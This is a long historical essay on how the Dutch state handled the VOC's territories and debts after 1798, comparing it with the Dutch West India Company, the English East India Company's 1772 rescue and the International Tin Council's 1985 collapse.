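Britain's reasons for waiting to invade Java disappeared in 1810. Napoleon annexed the Netherlands that July, which made Java a French possession. In December the British captured Mauritius, which freed ships and troops for a larger expedition. They landed on Java in August 1811, and its government capitulated on 17 September. Governor-General Jan Willem Janssens, who surrendered the island, had also surrendered the Cape to the British in 1806. Knaap and den Heijer attribute the speed of the collapse to the empire's isolation from the Netherlands, which had begun before 1800.

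The isolation had one advantage for the government in Batavia. Few Dutch ships could collect its coffee and sugar, so it sold them to Americans, Danes and other neutral traders who came to Java. It had its own crops, taxes and customers, and it did not have to pay the interest on the company's loans in Amsterdam. It also no longer had to support the Cape, which Britain had taken and which had usually cost more than it earned. A company whose head office has failed can leave behind a local government that still covers its costs, at least for a time.

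### New councils in the Netherlands, old officials in Batavia

Almost nobody in Batavia lost his job because of the takeover. Pieter Gerardus van Overstraten became Governor-General in 1796 and governed Java until he died in 1801, after the company's legal end. His successor, Johannes Siberg, had been the previous Governor-General's deputy and had sat with Nederburgh on the reform commission of 1793. The garrisons also stayed, now in the service of the Batavian Republic.

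The provincial councils changed just as little. In *The Dutch Colonial Archival Legacy in an Age of Regime Change*, Knaap (2012) traces the records of the councils in Bantam, Makassar, the Moluccas and on Java's north-east coast. The records continued until a new Governor-General abolished the councils in 1808, and in some places until 1810.

The officials in Batavia were loyal to the new Republic but did not want to adopt its principles, and they blocked anyone who called for liberal reforms. The East Indies Committee did not trust them but had no practical way to replace them during a war.

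In May 1800 the Council of Asiatic Possessions and Establishments succeeded the committee. Colenbrander's *Inventaris van de archieven van de Raad der Aziatische Bezittingen en Etablissementen* lists its departments from January 1801 as Asian affairs, trade and finance. The trade department had an armoury, a wine warehouse, a slaughterhouse, a shipyard and a foreman for the ropewalk, and the finance department had a pay office. Much of this organization was carried over from the old company.

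The council's surviving papers suggest that it could control little. Its drafts of ordinary letters to Batavia over more than six years fill one volume, while its drafts to people in Europe fill six. Reports from Batavia shrank by more than 90 per cent. This reduced contact gave officials on Java more freedom to govern as they liked and to make money privately. One of the council's special commissions had to investigate a shortfall left by H. C. Wegener, the late commissioner for native affairs.

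On 11 November 1802 the Batavian government appointed another commission to decide how the Republic should trade with and govern its possessions in the East Indies. Its task was to find the arrangement that would bring the most prosperity, benefit to Dutch trade and money for the treasury.

The main argument was about compulsory crops. Under the VOC, Javanese districts had to deliver fixed amounts of produce, as tribute or at low prices the company set. Dirk van Hogendorp, a former VOC official, wanted to let the Javanese own land, sell what they grew and pay taxes. Nederburgh, now back from Java, thought that without compulsion they would grow too little for export.

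The commission mostly sided with Nederburgh. Van Hogendorp's plan would have meant giving up a known income for an uncertain one while the Republic was badly in debt. A colonial charter followed in 1804, but it had not taken effect by 1806, when Napoleon made his brother Louis king of Holland.

King Louis replaced the council with a Ministry of Trade and Colonies, which he merged with the navy ministry in 1808. The minister, Paulus van der Heim, had no colonial experience. After France annexed Holland in 1810, the work moved to a department in Paris, which stayed open for two years after its last colony had fallen. In fifteen years, the committee, the council and the ministries had changed the offices in Europe far more than the government of Java.

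### Daendels, Raffles and the return of the Dutch

Herman Willem Daendels, a Patriot general whom King Louis appointed in January 1807, was the first Governor-General to break up the old administration. He reached Java a year later. His instructions allowed him to replace every member of the council in Batavia and reduced it to an advisory body. They also required him to end corruption and improve the position of ordinary Javanese and of slaves.

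Daendels gave officials fixed salaries and forbade them to accept gifts. He abolished the province of Java's North-East Coast and divided it into nine districts, which earned him the lasting hatred of its governor. But he kept the compulsory deliveries. He made the regents, the Javanese nobles who governed the districts, government appointees but paid them no salaries. They had to live on rice land assigned by the government and a share of the poll taxes and crop deliveries, so a regent's income still rose with the amount of coffee he collected.

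Daendels used forced labour to build the Great Post Road, which ran about a thousand kilometres along Java. Thousands of workers probably died, though the estimates are unreliable. He also needed money for a larger army. In 1810 he sold the district of Probolinggo to a Chinese businessman for a million rix-dollars, payable in instalments, and issued paper money against the expected payments. The buyer acquired the land and claims on the inhabitants' produce and labour.

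The British lieutenant-governor, Thomas Stamford Raffles, went further in principle. Between 1811 and 1816 he replaced most of the deliveries with a land rent, which cultivators could pay in cash or rice. But he kept compulsory coffee growing in the Priangan highlands of west Java because he needed the income. In 1812 British troops stormed and looted the palace of the sultan of Yogyakarta, an attack the VOC could not have afforded in its last years.

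When the Dutch returned in 1816, they kept the land rent at first. In 1825 a prince of Yogyakarta led a rebellion that became the Java War, which lasted until 1830 and killed about 200,000 Javanese. The war left the colonial government deep in debt. In 1830 a new Governor-General, Johannes van den Bosch, brought back compulsory crops on a much larger scale.

### What changed for the people governed

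A coffee grower in the Priangan highlands would have noticed few of these changes of government. His grandparents had been forced to grow coffee for the VOC, and he was forced to grow it for the Batavian Republic, King Louis, the British and the Dutch kingdom, usually delivering the crop through the same family of regents. The last compulsory coffee growing on Java ended in the early twentieth century.

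Under Van den Bosch's system, a village was supposed to set aside a fifth of its land for export crops such as sugar, coffee and indigo, which the government bought at a low fixed price. In return, the village would owe no land rent. Officials and regents received a percentage of the crop, so they often demanded more land and labour than the rules allowed. Many villages also had to pay the rent.

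The system made Java profitable for the Dutch state, which received more than 800 million guilders from it between 1831 and 1877, an average of over 17 million a year. In the 1850s this money made up roughly a third of the government's income.

Interest at 3 per cent on the VOC's estimated debt of 117 million guilders would have been 3.5 million a year, about a fifth of what Java paid. The government used Java's money to pay interest, reduce its debts, cut taxes and build railways. It had merged the company's bonds with the rest of the national debt, so nobody can say exactly how much of the coffee money went to the VOC's old creditors. Part of it certainly did, so Javanese villagers helped pay for the losses of a company that had once ruled them.

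Taking over the VOC thus turned out to be a good bargain for Dutch taxpayers, though it had looked like a very bad one in 1798. The territories had value, but the company had not found a way to extract enough from them. The state could extract more because it had an army that could win the Java War and enough credit to last beyond it.

The state was slow to end slavery. The VOC had owned and traded slaves, and slavery remained legal until 1860, more than sixty years after the takeover. The government then compensated owners on Java and Madura. Little changed on many other islands, partly because the government did not want to pay for freeing the slaves there and partly to avoid offending local rulers who owned them.

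The government in The Hague also conquered far more territory than the company had. Knaap and den Heijer point out that after 1784 the weakened VOC faced serious resistance around the Strait of Malacca, in Malabar and in the eastern archipelago. Between the 1840s and about 1910, Dutch armies brought nearly all of what is now Indonesia under direct or indirect rule.

In Ceylon, the VOC's coastal territories went to the English East India Company in 1796 and to the British Crown in 1802, according to the *Kandyan Convention* page of the National Archives of Sri Lanka. In 1815 Britain took the inland kingdom of Kandy, which had held out against Europeans for more than two hundred years.

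### Public control or a stronger owner?

The Cape best supports the view that nationalization brought a private government under public control. When the Dutch got the colony back in February 1803, the Batavian Republic governed it directly, as some settlers had asked in 1795. South African History Online's *21 February 1803* credits Commissioner-General De Mist and Governor Janssens with enlightened reforms and a great improvement on VOC rule. But they had less than three years, and they followed more than seven years of British government, so not every difference from 1795 was their doing.

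A territory could change owners without its government being reformed. King's Collections' *The government of the Cape* describes a 1796 manuscript, probably by the British war minister Henry Dundas, that proposed leaving the Cape's Dutch government structures as they were.

Public ownership eventually made the government of the East Indies answerable to the Dutch parliament. For most of the VOC's history, its directors had hardly had to explain their conduct in Asia to anyone. After the constitution of 1848, members of parliament could question ministers about the colonies, and critics in parliament helped to dismantle the compulsory sugar system from 1870. Shareholders probably would not have done that to a company that was paying good dividends.

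Half a century passed between the takeover and effective parliamentary control. The constitution of 1798 had promised published accounts and a yearly vote on colonial spending, but war and changes of regime made those promises almost meaningless. When parliament did gain control, it answered to Dutch voters, who benefited from Java's payments, while the Javanese had no vote.

For those first fifty years, the same coercive rule continued under a stronger owner. The state inherited the VOC's treaties, forts, officials and claims to Javanese crops and labour, and it used them more effectively than the company had. It also conquered Bali and built a road across Java, which the insolvent company could not have afforded to do.

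The main argument against this view is that a weak ruler can be as cruel as a strong one. The VOC paid its officials badly, and many of them made up the difference by taking coffee and money from the people they governed. Fixed salaries may have reduced this extortion even as official demands grew. The best test would be to compare how much coffee and how many days of labour each household in a few Priangan districts gave to the government and to its officials in the 1780s and in the 1830s.

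## Two other insolvent companies: the Dutch West India Company and the English East India Company

The VOC was one of several companies that governed territory, kept soldiers and ran out of money. The Dutch West India Company, its counterpart in the Atlantic, ran out of money twice. The States General refounded it in 1674 without most of its debts, and the Dutch state took it over in 1791. The English East India Company could not pay its bills in 1772. It borrowed from the British government, repaid the loan within about five years and lasted another century.

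### The West India Company begins again, 1674

The States General created the West India Company in 1621, as the Republic's war with Spain and Portugal resumed. It had a monopoly on Dutch trade with the Americas and West Africa, and five chambers modelled on the VOC's. It was supposed to fight the enemy overseas, largely at its own expense. Pieter Emmer's *West India Company, Dutch* reports that the company took three years to raise 6 million guilders, about as much as the VOC had raised in a month. Emmer thinks investors held back because private merchants were already trading successfully in the Atlantic, and because the company was partly meant to wage war.

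The Dutch West India Company spent about twenty-five years trying to take Brazil from Portugal, and lost its last stronghold there in 1654. It had raised its share capital to 17 million guilders by 1639, and after that it depended on short-term loans and war grants. The States General voted the grants, but the provinces had to pay them and left some 5 or 6 million guilders unpaid. The company's debt in 1649 is usually given as 36 million guilders, but this probably includes the share capital, so it may have owed outsiders about 19 million. In the late 1650s the creditors agreed to wait for their money in return for 4 per cent interest.

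By 1668 the Dutch West India Company could no longer pay for its trade with Africa. The directors set up a fund for that trade, separate from the old debts, and investors put in about 700,000 guilders in return for a third of the profits. The VOC's new lenders in 1781 were not protected from its old debts in this way.

Directors, shareholders and bondholders spent the next six years arguing about a permanent solution. They soon dropped the idea of selling the company's property, because selling the overseas possessions was not feasible and the proceeds would hardly have reduced the debt. The bondholders proposed leasing the gold trade to the VOC for 150,000 guilders a year, enough to run the African forts, but the directors refused. The charter expired at the end of 1671, and the States General extended it for short periods during the war with France and England. On 20 September 1674 they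 dissolved the company and chartered a new one with the same name. Friesland, which had no chamber in the company, was the only province to vote against this.

Investors could exchange their old claims for shares in the new company, but most had to pay cash to do so. Those who did not pay lost their claims. The table's last column gives the share price, as a percentage of face value, at which an investor would recover the cash paid.

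| Claim of 1,000 guilders on the old company | New shares at face value | Cash payment | Break-even share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 150 | 40 | 27 |
| Money lent before 1656 | 300 | 80 | 27 |
| Money lent after 1656 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The new shares rose above face value only during two bursts of speculation, in 1688 and 1720, so even the most favoured creditors took a loss unless they sold then. Many bondholders were former employees, including Protestant ministers from Brazil, who had to accept bonds instead of wages. By 1695 the cash payments had brought in 1.24 million guilders.

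The exchange cancelled most of the old debts at no cost to the state. It turned the creditors from bondholders, who could demand repayment, into shareholders, who could only hope for dividends. The VOC's offer of 1782, by contrast, added to its debt.

By 1790 the VOC could hardly have copied the settlement of 1674. Holland's guarantees of VOC bonds had kept the company open, but an investor who held a guaranteed bond had no reason to exchange it for a doubtful share worth a fraction of the amount. Unless Holland broke its promise, the province would have had to bear the loss instead of the lenders.

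The new West India Company was also much cheaper to restart than the VOC would have been. The old company had already lost Brazil and New Netherland, its colony in North America, so the new one mainly needed money for African forts and a few Caribbean islands. It kept the five chambers but cut the number of directors from 74 to 50. Only a third came from the old board, while shareholders and bondholders supplied a third each. The directors had to produce accounts every three years.

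The company did not recover its military role. In November 1672 the States General had allowed warships from Amsterdam's admiralty, one of the Republic's regional navy boards, to operate in the company's territory. Over the next few years the admiralties fought for colonies in the Caribbean and North America instead of the company, which had kept its forts and charter but could no longer afford a war.

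### The state takes over the West India Company, 1791–92

The new company lost its monopoly on the slave trade in 1734. Emmer calls it a "body without a soul" after that, because its main remaining task was governing the possessions it still had. In the war of 1780–84, St Eustatius and two neighbouring islands changed hands three times, and trade shrank.

According to van Marle (1973), in *Inventaris van het archief van de Directie ad Interim*, the Dutch West India Company's Amsterdam chamber alone expected a shortfall of 50,000 guilders at the end of 1790, and the budget for 1791 showed a shortfall of more than a million. The charter was about to expire, and the directors asked the States General and Holland for help. Van de Spiegel, Holland's chief minister, pressed instead for the company to be dissolved. The state took over its debts and possessions, and shareholders could exchange their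 shares at 30 per cent for what Emmer describes as government bonds. The historian Norbert Schneeloch calculated that the refounded company had a nominal capital of 6.3 million guilders. If the capital had not changed, the shares cost the state at most 1.9 million.

*Inventaris van het archief van de Tweede West-Indische Compagnie (WIC)* (Telting, van Marle and Kortlang, 1902) dates the States General's resolution to 13 September 1791 and the company's end to 31 December. The old directors stayed on for a time under supervision, as thanks for their services. The most senior lawyer and bookkeepers moved to the new administration with a promise that they could keep their posts. A Council of the Colonies took charge in November 1792, with branch offices in the old chamber towns.

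Van de Spiegel wanted the same solution for the VOC. His success with the West India Company is the best evidence that the old Republic could have nationalized the VOC without a revolution. But the West India Company was a much easier case, because the state could buy out its shareholders for about 2 million guilders, while the VOC had debts of 91 million and far more jobs and offices to defend.

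### The English company runs short, 1772

The English East India Company became a territorial ruler in 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, the governor who obtained the grant, estimated that it would bring in £4 million a year, leaving £1.65 million after expenses. At 11 guilders to the pound, that surplus was about 18 million guilders, nearly as much as the VOC earned from a year's auctions.

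The shareholders wanted their part immediately. They overruled the directors and raised the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12½ per cent in 1767, according to *Government of India*, a legal history of British rule. Parliament then limited the dividend to 10 per cent and demanded £400,000 a year for the Treasury. Two years later it let the company return to 12½ per cent in steps.

Most of the expected surplus never appeared. The company had an army of about 30,000 men and paid about £1 million a year to the emperor, the Nawab of Bengal and other Indian rulers and notables. Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated its forces in the south and dictated peace in 1769. *Government of India* estimates that the famine of 1770 killed more than a third of Bengal's inhabitants. By then the company's debts had passed £6 million.

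Meanwhile, the company's employees were sending their fortunes home in bills of exchange, as the VOC's employees did. Bowen (2009) explains in *The East India Company crisis of 1772* that by the summer of 1771, people who followed the company's affairs had realized that the bills from Bengal far exceeded the limits set in 1768 and 1769. The company had received the money in Bengal but had to pay the bills in London.

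Credit then became scarce. In June 1772 the London banker Alexander Fordyce lost £300,000 betting that the company's shares would fall, and the panic that followed spread to Scotland and the Dutch Republic. In the second half of the year the company defaulted on its customs payments and then failed to repay large loans from the Bank of England, according to Bowen's *Attempts at reform (II)* (2009). In July the directors admitted that the company was £1,293,000 short of what it needed for the next three months. In August the chairman and his deputy told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save it. The company had kept declaring dividends of 12 and 12½ per cent until the crash.

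### The loan and the Regulating Act of 1773

Parliament lent the company £1.4 million (about 15 million guilders) at 4 per cent. It also suspended the yearly payment of £400,000 until the company had repaid the loan. Five years of full payments would have come to £2 million, more than the loan. The actual benefit was smaller, because the existing agreement already reduced the payment if the dividend fell below 10 per cent.

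The conditions dealt directly with the causes of the shortage:

- The company could pay a dividend of no more than 6 per cent until it had repaid the loan, and no more than 7 per cent until it had reduced its bond debt to £1.5 million.
- It could accept no more than £300,000 a year in bills from its servants in India.
- It had to submit its accounts to the Treasury every six months.
- It had to export a fixed value of British goods to its settlements.

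Cutting the dividend from 12½ to 6 per cent on a share capital of £3.2 million saved about £208,000 a year, nearly four times the first year's interest on the loan.

The government also helped the company sell its tea. American Heritage's *1772 Two Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* recounts that in May 1773 Parliament let the company sell directly to the American colonies through its own agents and refunded the duties it had paid in England. The company could now undercut smugglers, but the government kept a small tax on tea in America to uphold its claim that it could tax the colonists. That December, protesters in Boston threw the company's tea into the harbour.

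A separate law, the Regulating Act, changed how the company governed. North thought the Crown would run the territories better than the directors, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, but he left the company in charge of them. The Act named a governor-general and four councillors to govern Bengal. For five years, only the king could remove them, and only if the directors asked. Madras and Bombay could no longer start wars or make treaties without Bengal's consent, except in emergencies or on special orders from London.

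The Act also created a supreme court in Calcutta with judges appointed by the Crown and banned officials from taking presents from Indian rulers. The directors had fourteen days to send the government copies of letters from Bengal about revenue, war and administration. The company paid for the new system, including £25,000 a year for the governor-general.

North and his colleagues intended these arrangements to be temporary, as Bowen (2009) notes in *Conclusion*. The arrangements worked badly in Bengal, where three of the councillors regularly outvoted Governor-General Warren Hastings and the new court quarrelled with the council over its powers. The financial measures worked better, and by 1778 the company had repaid the loan and was on its way to reducing its other debts.

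### How Parliament removed the company's powers

The company needed public money again during the American war. It could not make the payments that an Act of 1781 required, and in 1783 Parliament gave it more time and another advance. *East India Company Debts*, a law from the following year, records that Parliament still allowed a dividend of 4 per cent that Christmas. Two parliamentary committees had meanwhile condemned the company's government in India. The House of Commons and the directors wanted Hastings recalled, but the shareholders kept him in office.

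Charles James Fox, a leading minister, proposed to replace the directors with seven commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents objected that he and his friends would control every appointment in India, and the king had the bill defeated in the House of Lords. William Pitt's Act of 1784 avoided this objection by letting the directors still choose most of the officials. It gave a government Board of Control the power to read all the company's papers and rewrite its orders on war, government and revenue.

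In 1813 the English East India Company lost its monopoly of trade with India. Governor-General Wellesley's conquests between 1798 and 1805 had put it back in debt. According to UK Parliament's *Petition from the East India Company*, it borrowed £1.5 million in government bills and raised another £2.5 million under an Act of 1812. Napoleon had closed European ports to British merchants, who demanded access to Asia instead. The company replied that it could not govern India without its trading profits. But its accounts, like the VOC's, did not separate trade from government, so nobody could tell whether the Indian trade made a profit. Parliament let the company keep its monopoly of the tea trade and of trade with China for twenty years.

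In 1833 a reformed Parliament that favoured free trade ended the company's remaining monopoly and ordered it to close its commercial business, but let it go on governing India for the Crown. *Government of India* explains that the law moved the company's debts onto India's revenues, along with a dividend of £630,000 a year. The law also set aside £2 million to grow with interest until it reached £12 million, enough to buy out the shareholders at £200 for every £100 of stock. At 4½ per cent a year, that would take about forty-one years.

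An Act of 1853 ended the directors' control of appointments and led to competitive examinations for the civil service. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Parliament responded in 1858 by transferring the company's territories, army and remaining powers to the Crown. The company survived mainly to pay dividends until it was dissolved in 1874.

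### The English company in 1772 and the VOC in 1781

*Government of India* suggests as a general rule that a government soon becomes financially responsible for any chartered company that rules a large territory, and then takes control of the company. The English company fits this rule well, since it needed help within seven years of acquiring Bengal's revenue. The VOC fits less well because it ruled territory for more than a century and a half before the provinces had to rescue it. In 1674 the Dutch state let the West India Company's investors bear the loss. The rule also does not explain why the VOC and the English company fared so differently after their rescues.

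| | English company, 1772 | VOC, 1781 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the shortage | High dividends, Indian wars and bills from Bengal, followed by a credit crisis | War stopped the return fleets, and lenders called in short-term loans |
| Territorial revenue | Large, though far below Clive's estimate after expenses | Too small to cover the cost of government |
| Rescuer | The British Parliament, at peace | Mainly the province of Holland, at war |
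| Price of rescue | Limits on dividends and bills, regular accounts, a new government for Bengal | A pledge of the company's property, and supervision that was weak until 1790 |

The cause of the cash shortage best explains the English company's quick recovery. Its ships were still arriving in 1772, so it needed a loan only until it could sell more goods and cut its payments, whereas the VOC had to borrow to replace lost sales. The size of the debt cannot explain the difference, because the English company owed about 66 million guilders, more than twice the higher estimate for the VOC in 1780.

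At first, Bengal's revenue hurt the company as well as helping it. It encouraged shareholders to demand higher dividends and the government to demand a share before anyone knew how much would be left after paying the army. Over the following decades, it became the company's main advantage. The company could stop trading in 1833 and still pay its shareholders from Indian taxes. The VOC had no comparable income.

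Britain was the stronger rescuer, even though Holland had probably lent or guaranteed about 46 million guilders by 1790, three times the British loan of 1773. Britain's advantage was partly political, because Parliament could provide the money and change the company's government in the same session, while Holland had to get the consent of the States General and overcome Zeeland's resistance. The British conditions probably also helped the company repay, because they stopped it from spending the loan on dividends or unlimited bills.

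The war of 1780–84 allows a fairer comparison, because both companies needed public money afterwards. The VOC lost ships and posts to the British, while the English company kept Bengal. Britain then cut its tea duty in 1784, which brought the English company the customers of smugglers who had been buying from the VOC. These advantages might have saved the English company even if Parliament had imposed looser conditions in 1773.

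However, the English company did not stay independent for that extra century. Pitt's Act put its directors under a government board twelve years after the crisis of 1772. The VOC's directors stayed in office for fifteen years after the default of 1781, although under growing supervision. The main difference came afterwards, when the Dutch revolutionaries abolished the VOC's board and the British kept the English company's directors as administrators. Unlike the revolutionaries, British politicians had a reason to keep the directors, since they did not trust one another with control of appointments in India.

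## The International Tin Council: a treaty body that ran out of money in 1985

The chartered companies each had one state to turn to when their money ran out. The International Tin Council belonged to 23 states and the European Economic Community, and when it defaulted in October 1985, its members left most of its creditors unpaid for more than four years. Governments had set it up to steady the world price of tin, under a treaty that took effect in 1956. It had no territory or soldiers, but like the companies, it traded on its own account and borrowed from commercial lenders.

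### The price band and the buffer stock

The Council set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin, at first £640 and £880 a tonne. An official called the buffer stock manager bought tin when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive. If that failed to hold the price, the Council could limit its producing members' exports. Consuming countries joined because they expected the stock to help them when prices were high as much as it helped the mines when prices were low.

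At first the manager could not borrow. In 1958 he ran out of money trying to defend the floor price and failed to hold it, but the Council survived because it owed the banks nothing and still had its tin. The second agreement, in force from 1961, let the Council borrow against its tin.

The third agreement added the aim of raising developing countries' earnings from tin. In *Conduct Unbecoming*, a legal history of the collapse, Mallory (1990) considers the conflict between this aim and keeping the price stable the most important cause of the Council's failure. A buffer stock that trades around the long-run average price may be able to sell what it buys, but if the floor is above that average, it has to keep buying. The Council raised its price band regularly and never lowered it.

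The voting rules made a cut in the floor price unlikely. Producers and consumers each had 1,000 votes as a group, and major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes in each group, so Malaysia alone could block a cut.

### Why the stock kept growing

In 1981 a world recession reduced tin consumption to 85 per cent of production, but the Council still raised its price band late that year. Malaysia had been secretly buying tin, which made the market look stronger than it was. The United States and Bolivia then refused to join the sixth agreement, which began in 1982, and the remaining members contributed less than planned. Hansard (1985), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives their initial contributions as the equivalent of 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne, or about £139 million.

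The manager bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982 alone. The Council's producing members also cut their exports by almost 40 per cent, but the high price rewarded everyone who ignored the limits. Brazil, which had never joined, increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, and smugglers in South-East Asia sold about the same amount. Between 1980 and 1984 the share of world production under the Council's control fell from 74 to 52 per cent, and by 1984 only heavy buying was holding up its price. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986), an article in the *IDS Bulletin*, concludes that to survive, commodity agreements need realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production.

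The Council set its price band in Malaysian ringgits but did most of its borrowing and trading in pounds. As the ringgit rose with the US dollar against the pound, the floor price in pounds climbed from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. New tin cost more, but the tin already in the warehouse was also worth more in pounds and could support larger loans, which hid the danger. In April and May 1985 the pound recovered, and the sterling value of that tin fell. Banks asked for more security and brokers for larger deposits, but the Council had already spent its cash.

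The manager had also been signing forward contracts, agreements to buy tin later at a price fixed in advance. The contracts required little money at the start. They held up the market price, which raised the value of the tin pledged to the banks and made further borrowing easier. Mallory compares this to a pyramid scheme.

In February 1984 a Bank of England official warned the London Metal Exchange, where the Council traded, not to assume that any government would provide more money. In May 1985 the Council's chairman told members that if the market collapsed, the tin might not cover the debts. In September some producing countries agreed to plan a £60 million contribution. One offered an early instalment but never paid it. The banks then froze the Council's credit. On 24 October the Council's manager telephoned the Exchange to say he had run out of funds, and the Exchange suspended tin trading.

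### How a fall in price ruins such a borrower

The banks required tin worth 125 per cent of each loan, so tin worth £100 could secure a loan of £80. A borrower could still borrow far more than its original tin was worth by using each loan to buy more tin and pledging that too. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tonnes at £10,000 each, worth £100 million. It borrows £80 million and buys 8,000 tonnes, borrows £64 million against those, and continues until the loans become negligible. Each round is 80 per cent of the one before, so the total value of its tin approaches £100 million ÷ (1 − 0.8), or £500 million. That is 50,000 tonnes of tin, held against debts of £400 million.

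If the price falls by 5 per cent, the tin is worth £475 million and can secure only £380 million. The borrower has no cash, so it must sell tin to repay the banks. Every sale also reduces the security for the remaining loans, so it has to sell £100 million worth rather than £20 million. That leaves £375 million of tin against £300 million of debt. A 5 per cent fall therefore forces it to sell more than a fifth of its stock, and those sales will push the price down further.

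If the borrower sells nothing and the price falls by 20 per cent, its tin is worth exactly what it owes. At £6,000 a tonne, it owes £100 million more than its tin is worth.

The forward contracts made the Council's actual position more complicated. Its auditors put its gross liabilities at £897 million. Mallory's account of their report implies that 120,819 tonnes of tin still had no price and probably no buyer. The table compares the two figures, although they may not cover exactly the same contracts.

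| Price per tonne | Value of 120,819 tonnes (£ million) | Value minus liabilities (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| £8,900, just before the halt | 1,075 | 178 |
| £6,250, the Exchange's settlement price in March 1986 | 755 | −142 |
| £4,000, slightly above the market later that month | 483 | −414 |

On these figures, the Council was solvent only at a price that depended on its own buying. Even the middle row is optimistic, because 120,819 tonnes was about eight months of world consumption, more than the market could have absorbed quickly. The VOC's assets were also worth much less once it stopped trading, but the VOC had not been borrowing to support their price.

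### Why the governments refused to pay

The council owed about a third of the £897 million to sixteen banks and other financial institutions, and the rest to thirteen metal brokers. One broker on the Exchange went bankrupt and six others had to give up their places on the trading floor. As the tin price fell, mines closed, eliminating 5,000 jobs in Malaysia and 8,500 in Thailand.

The banks claimed they had always thought they were lending to governments. Mallory does not believe them. Lenders to creditworthy states do not usually demand security worth 125 per cent of the loan, and the banks' first request after the default was for government guarantees. But the banks may well have expected a rescue, even without a right to one. Members had helped other international bodies that ran out of money, and The Spectator (1985) reported legal advice to Britain's Department of Trade that the Council's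 members would have to cover its losses.

In November 1985 the banks offered to lend the Council £550 million for three years if its members guaranteed its debts. The members refused in December because the plan cost too much and accepting it would have come close to admitting that the debts were theirs. Several European governments saw the Council as an independent commercial enterprise that they had no duty to save.

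The creditors then proposed a new company that would take over the Council's tin and debts and sell the tin over three years. Governments would put in £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. The plan would have capped the governments' losses without making them accept liability, and most members gave it conditional support. Indonesia and Thailand rejected it on 6 March 1986. Indonesia objected that it would gain too little, though its share would have been only £15 million. The plan would have paid the creditors without restoring support for the tin price. A minister told Parliament on 7 March that Britain had been ready to pay its share and had urged the others to do the same (Hansard, 1986).

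The province of Holland had kept lending to the VOC partly to protect its earlier loans and guarantees, but the Council's members had no such guarantees. If they refused to pay, they lost the capital they had already put in, and the creditors bore the rest of the loss. Producing countries still had a reason to prevent a collapse, because it would close their mines, but each would have preferred the others to pay.

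### The litigation, 1986–89

The Council's immunity was the creditors' first obstacle. Under a British order of 1972, creditors could not sue it in the United Kingdom unless it had waived its immunity or they were enforcing an arbitration award. Many of the brokers' contracts had arbitration clauses, but several banks had left them out of theirs. Standard Chartered Bank had a waiver in its loan letter, and in April 1986 it and two brokers obtained settlements, mostly in tin. The Council then had almost nothing left, and it could not pay when another broker, J.H. Rayner, won an arbitration award of about £16 million.

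Rayner and other creditors therefore sued the member governments. They lost in the High Court in 1987 and, by two judges to one, in the Court of Appeal in 1988. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave the final judgment on 26 October 1989. The judgment is usually known as *J.H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry*, but it is published under the name of another case decided with it, *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). The creditors had four main arguments.

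| The creditors' argument | The Lords' answer |
|---|---|
| The Council was just a name under which its members traded. | The 1972 order gave it the legal capacities of a company, so it was a separate legal person. |
| Its members were also liable under English law. | Only the parties to a contract are liable under it. |
| International law makes members liable unless the treaty excludes this. | There was no convincing evidence of such a rule, and English courts could not enforce it. |
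| The Council was acting as its members' agent. | The order let it make contracts in its own right, and the treaty could not override the order. |

The member governments won because they did not owe the Council's debts, not because of state immunity. The Court of Appeal had held that they could not use immunity to block these claims, since the transactions were commercial.

The creditors' best argument was that the treaty did not specify whether members were liable for the Council's debts. Earlier agreements had protected members from obligations for at least some of its borrowing, but the sixth had no such clause. Although it required members to cover any shortfall in what the Council owed its staff, its rules for closing the buffer stock assumed that sales of tin would always repay the loans. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Nourse concluded from international legal writing that members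 were liable when a treaty did not address the question. But the sixth agreement also let governments guarantee the Council's borrowing up to fixed amounts, a provision they would hardly have needed if they were already liable for all of it.

Lord Templeman, a judge in the House of Lords, also saw a practical problem. If the creditors won, they would all collect from the British government, which would then have to recover the money from the other members. Some might offer equal shares, others only shares in proportion to their contributions, and some nothing, and an English court could not settle that dispute.

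Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He wanted the governments to pay in proportion to what they had put into the buffer stock, but said they would have to arrange this through diplomacy.

One creditor had also asked the High Court to wind up the Council so that a liquidator could claim contributions from its members. The court refused because the Council was not an English company. Another creditor asked for a receiver to pursue the same claims, but the courts held that any right to contributions would come from the treaty, which they could not enforce. Like the VOC, the Council could not pay its debts but never went through a legal bankruptcy.

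The judgment settled only English law, and Mallory reports that courts in Malaysia and New York had refused to recognize the Council's immunity. But he expected the case to have wide effects. Unless the members have promised otherwise, anyone who lends to a separate international body should expect to be repaid only from that body's own assets. A similar agreement for rubber limited its members' liability to what they had contributed.

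### The settlement and the end of the Council

The member governments had won in court, but they still paid part of the debt, without admitting liability. In January 1990 a British minister announced that all the known creditors of the buffer stock supported a settlement of £182.5 million, payable on 30 March (Hansard, 1990). Mallory puts this at about 40 per cent of their claims, though it was 36 per cent of the £513 million that creditors were claiming in 1989.

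The court victory does not seem to have made the settlement cheaper. The creditors had reportedly been willing to accept £182.5 million before the Lords ruled, when members were offering £150 million. Britain and Japan closed the gap by paying more than their share. Britain's contribution was up to £31.79 million, or 17 per cent of the total, although it had supplied less than 6 per cent of the members' initial capital.

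The VOC's lenders were promised more in 1798, when the Dutch state took over all of the company's debts. The Tin Council's creditors received cash, but they had to accept less than half of what they claimed.

The Council stopped supporting the tin price in October 1985 but was not dissolved for almost five more years. Court orders took its remaining cash in July 1988, and it had to dismiss its staff. The sixth agreement expired on 30 June 1989. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes terminating the Headquarters Agreement* (1990) dates the Council's dissolution to 31 July 1990.

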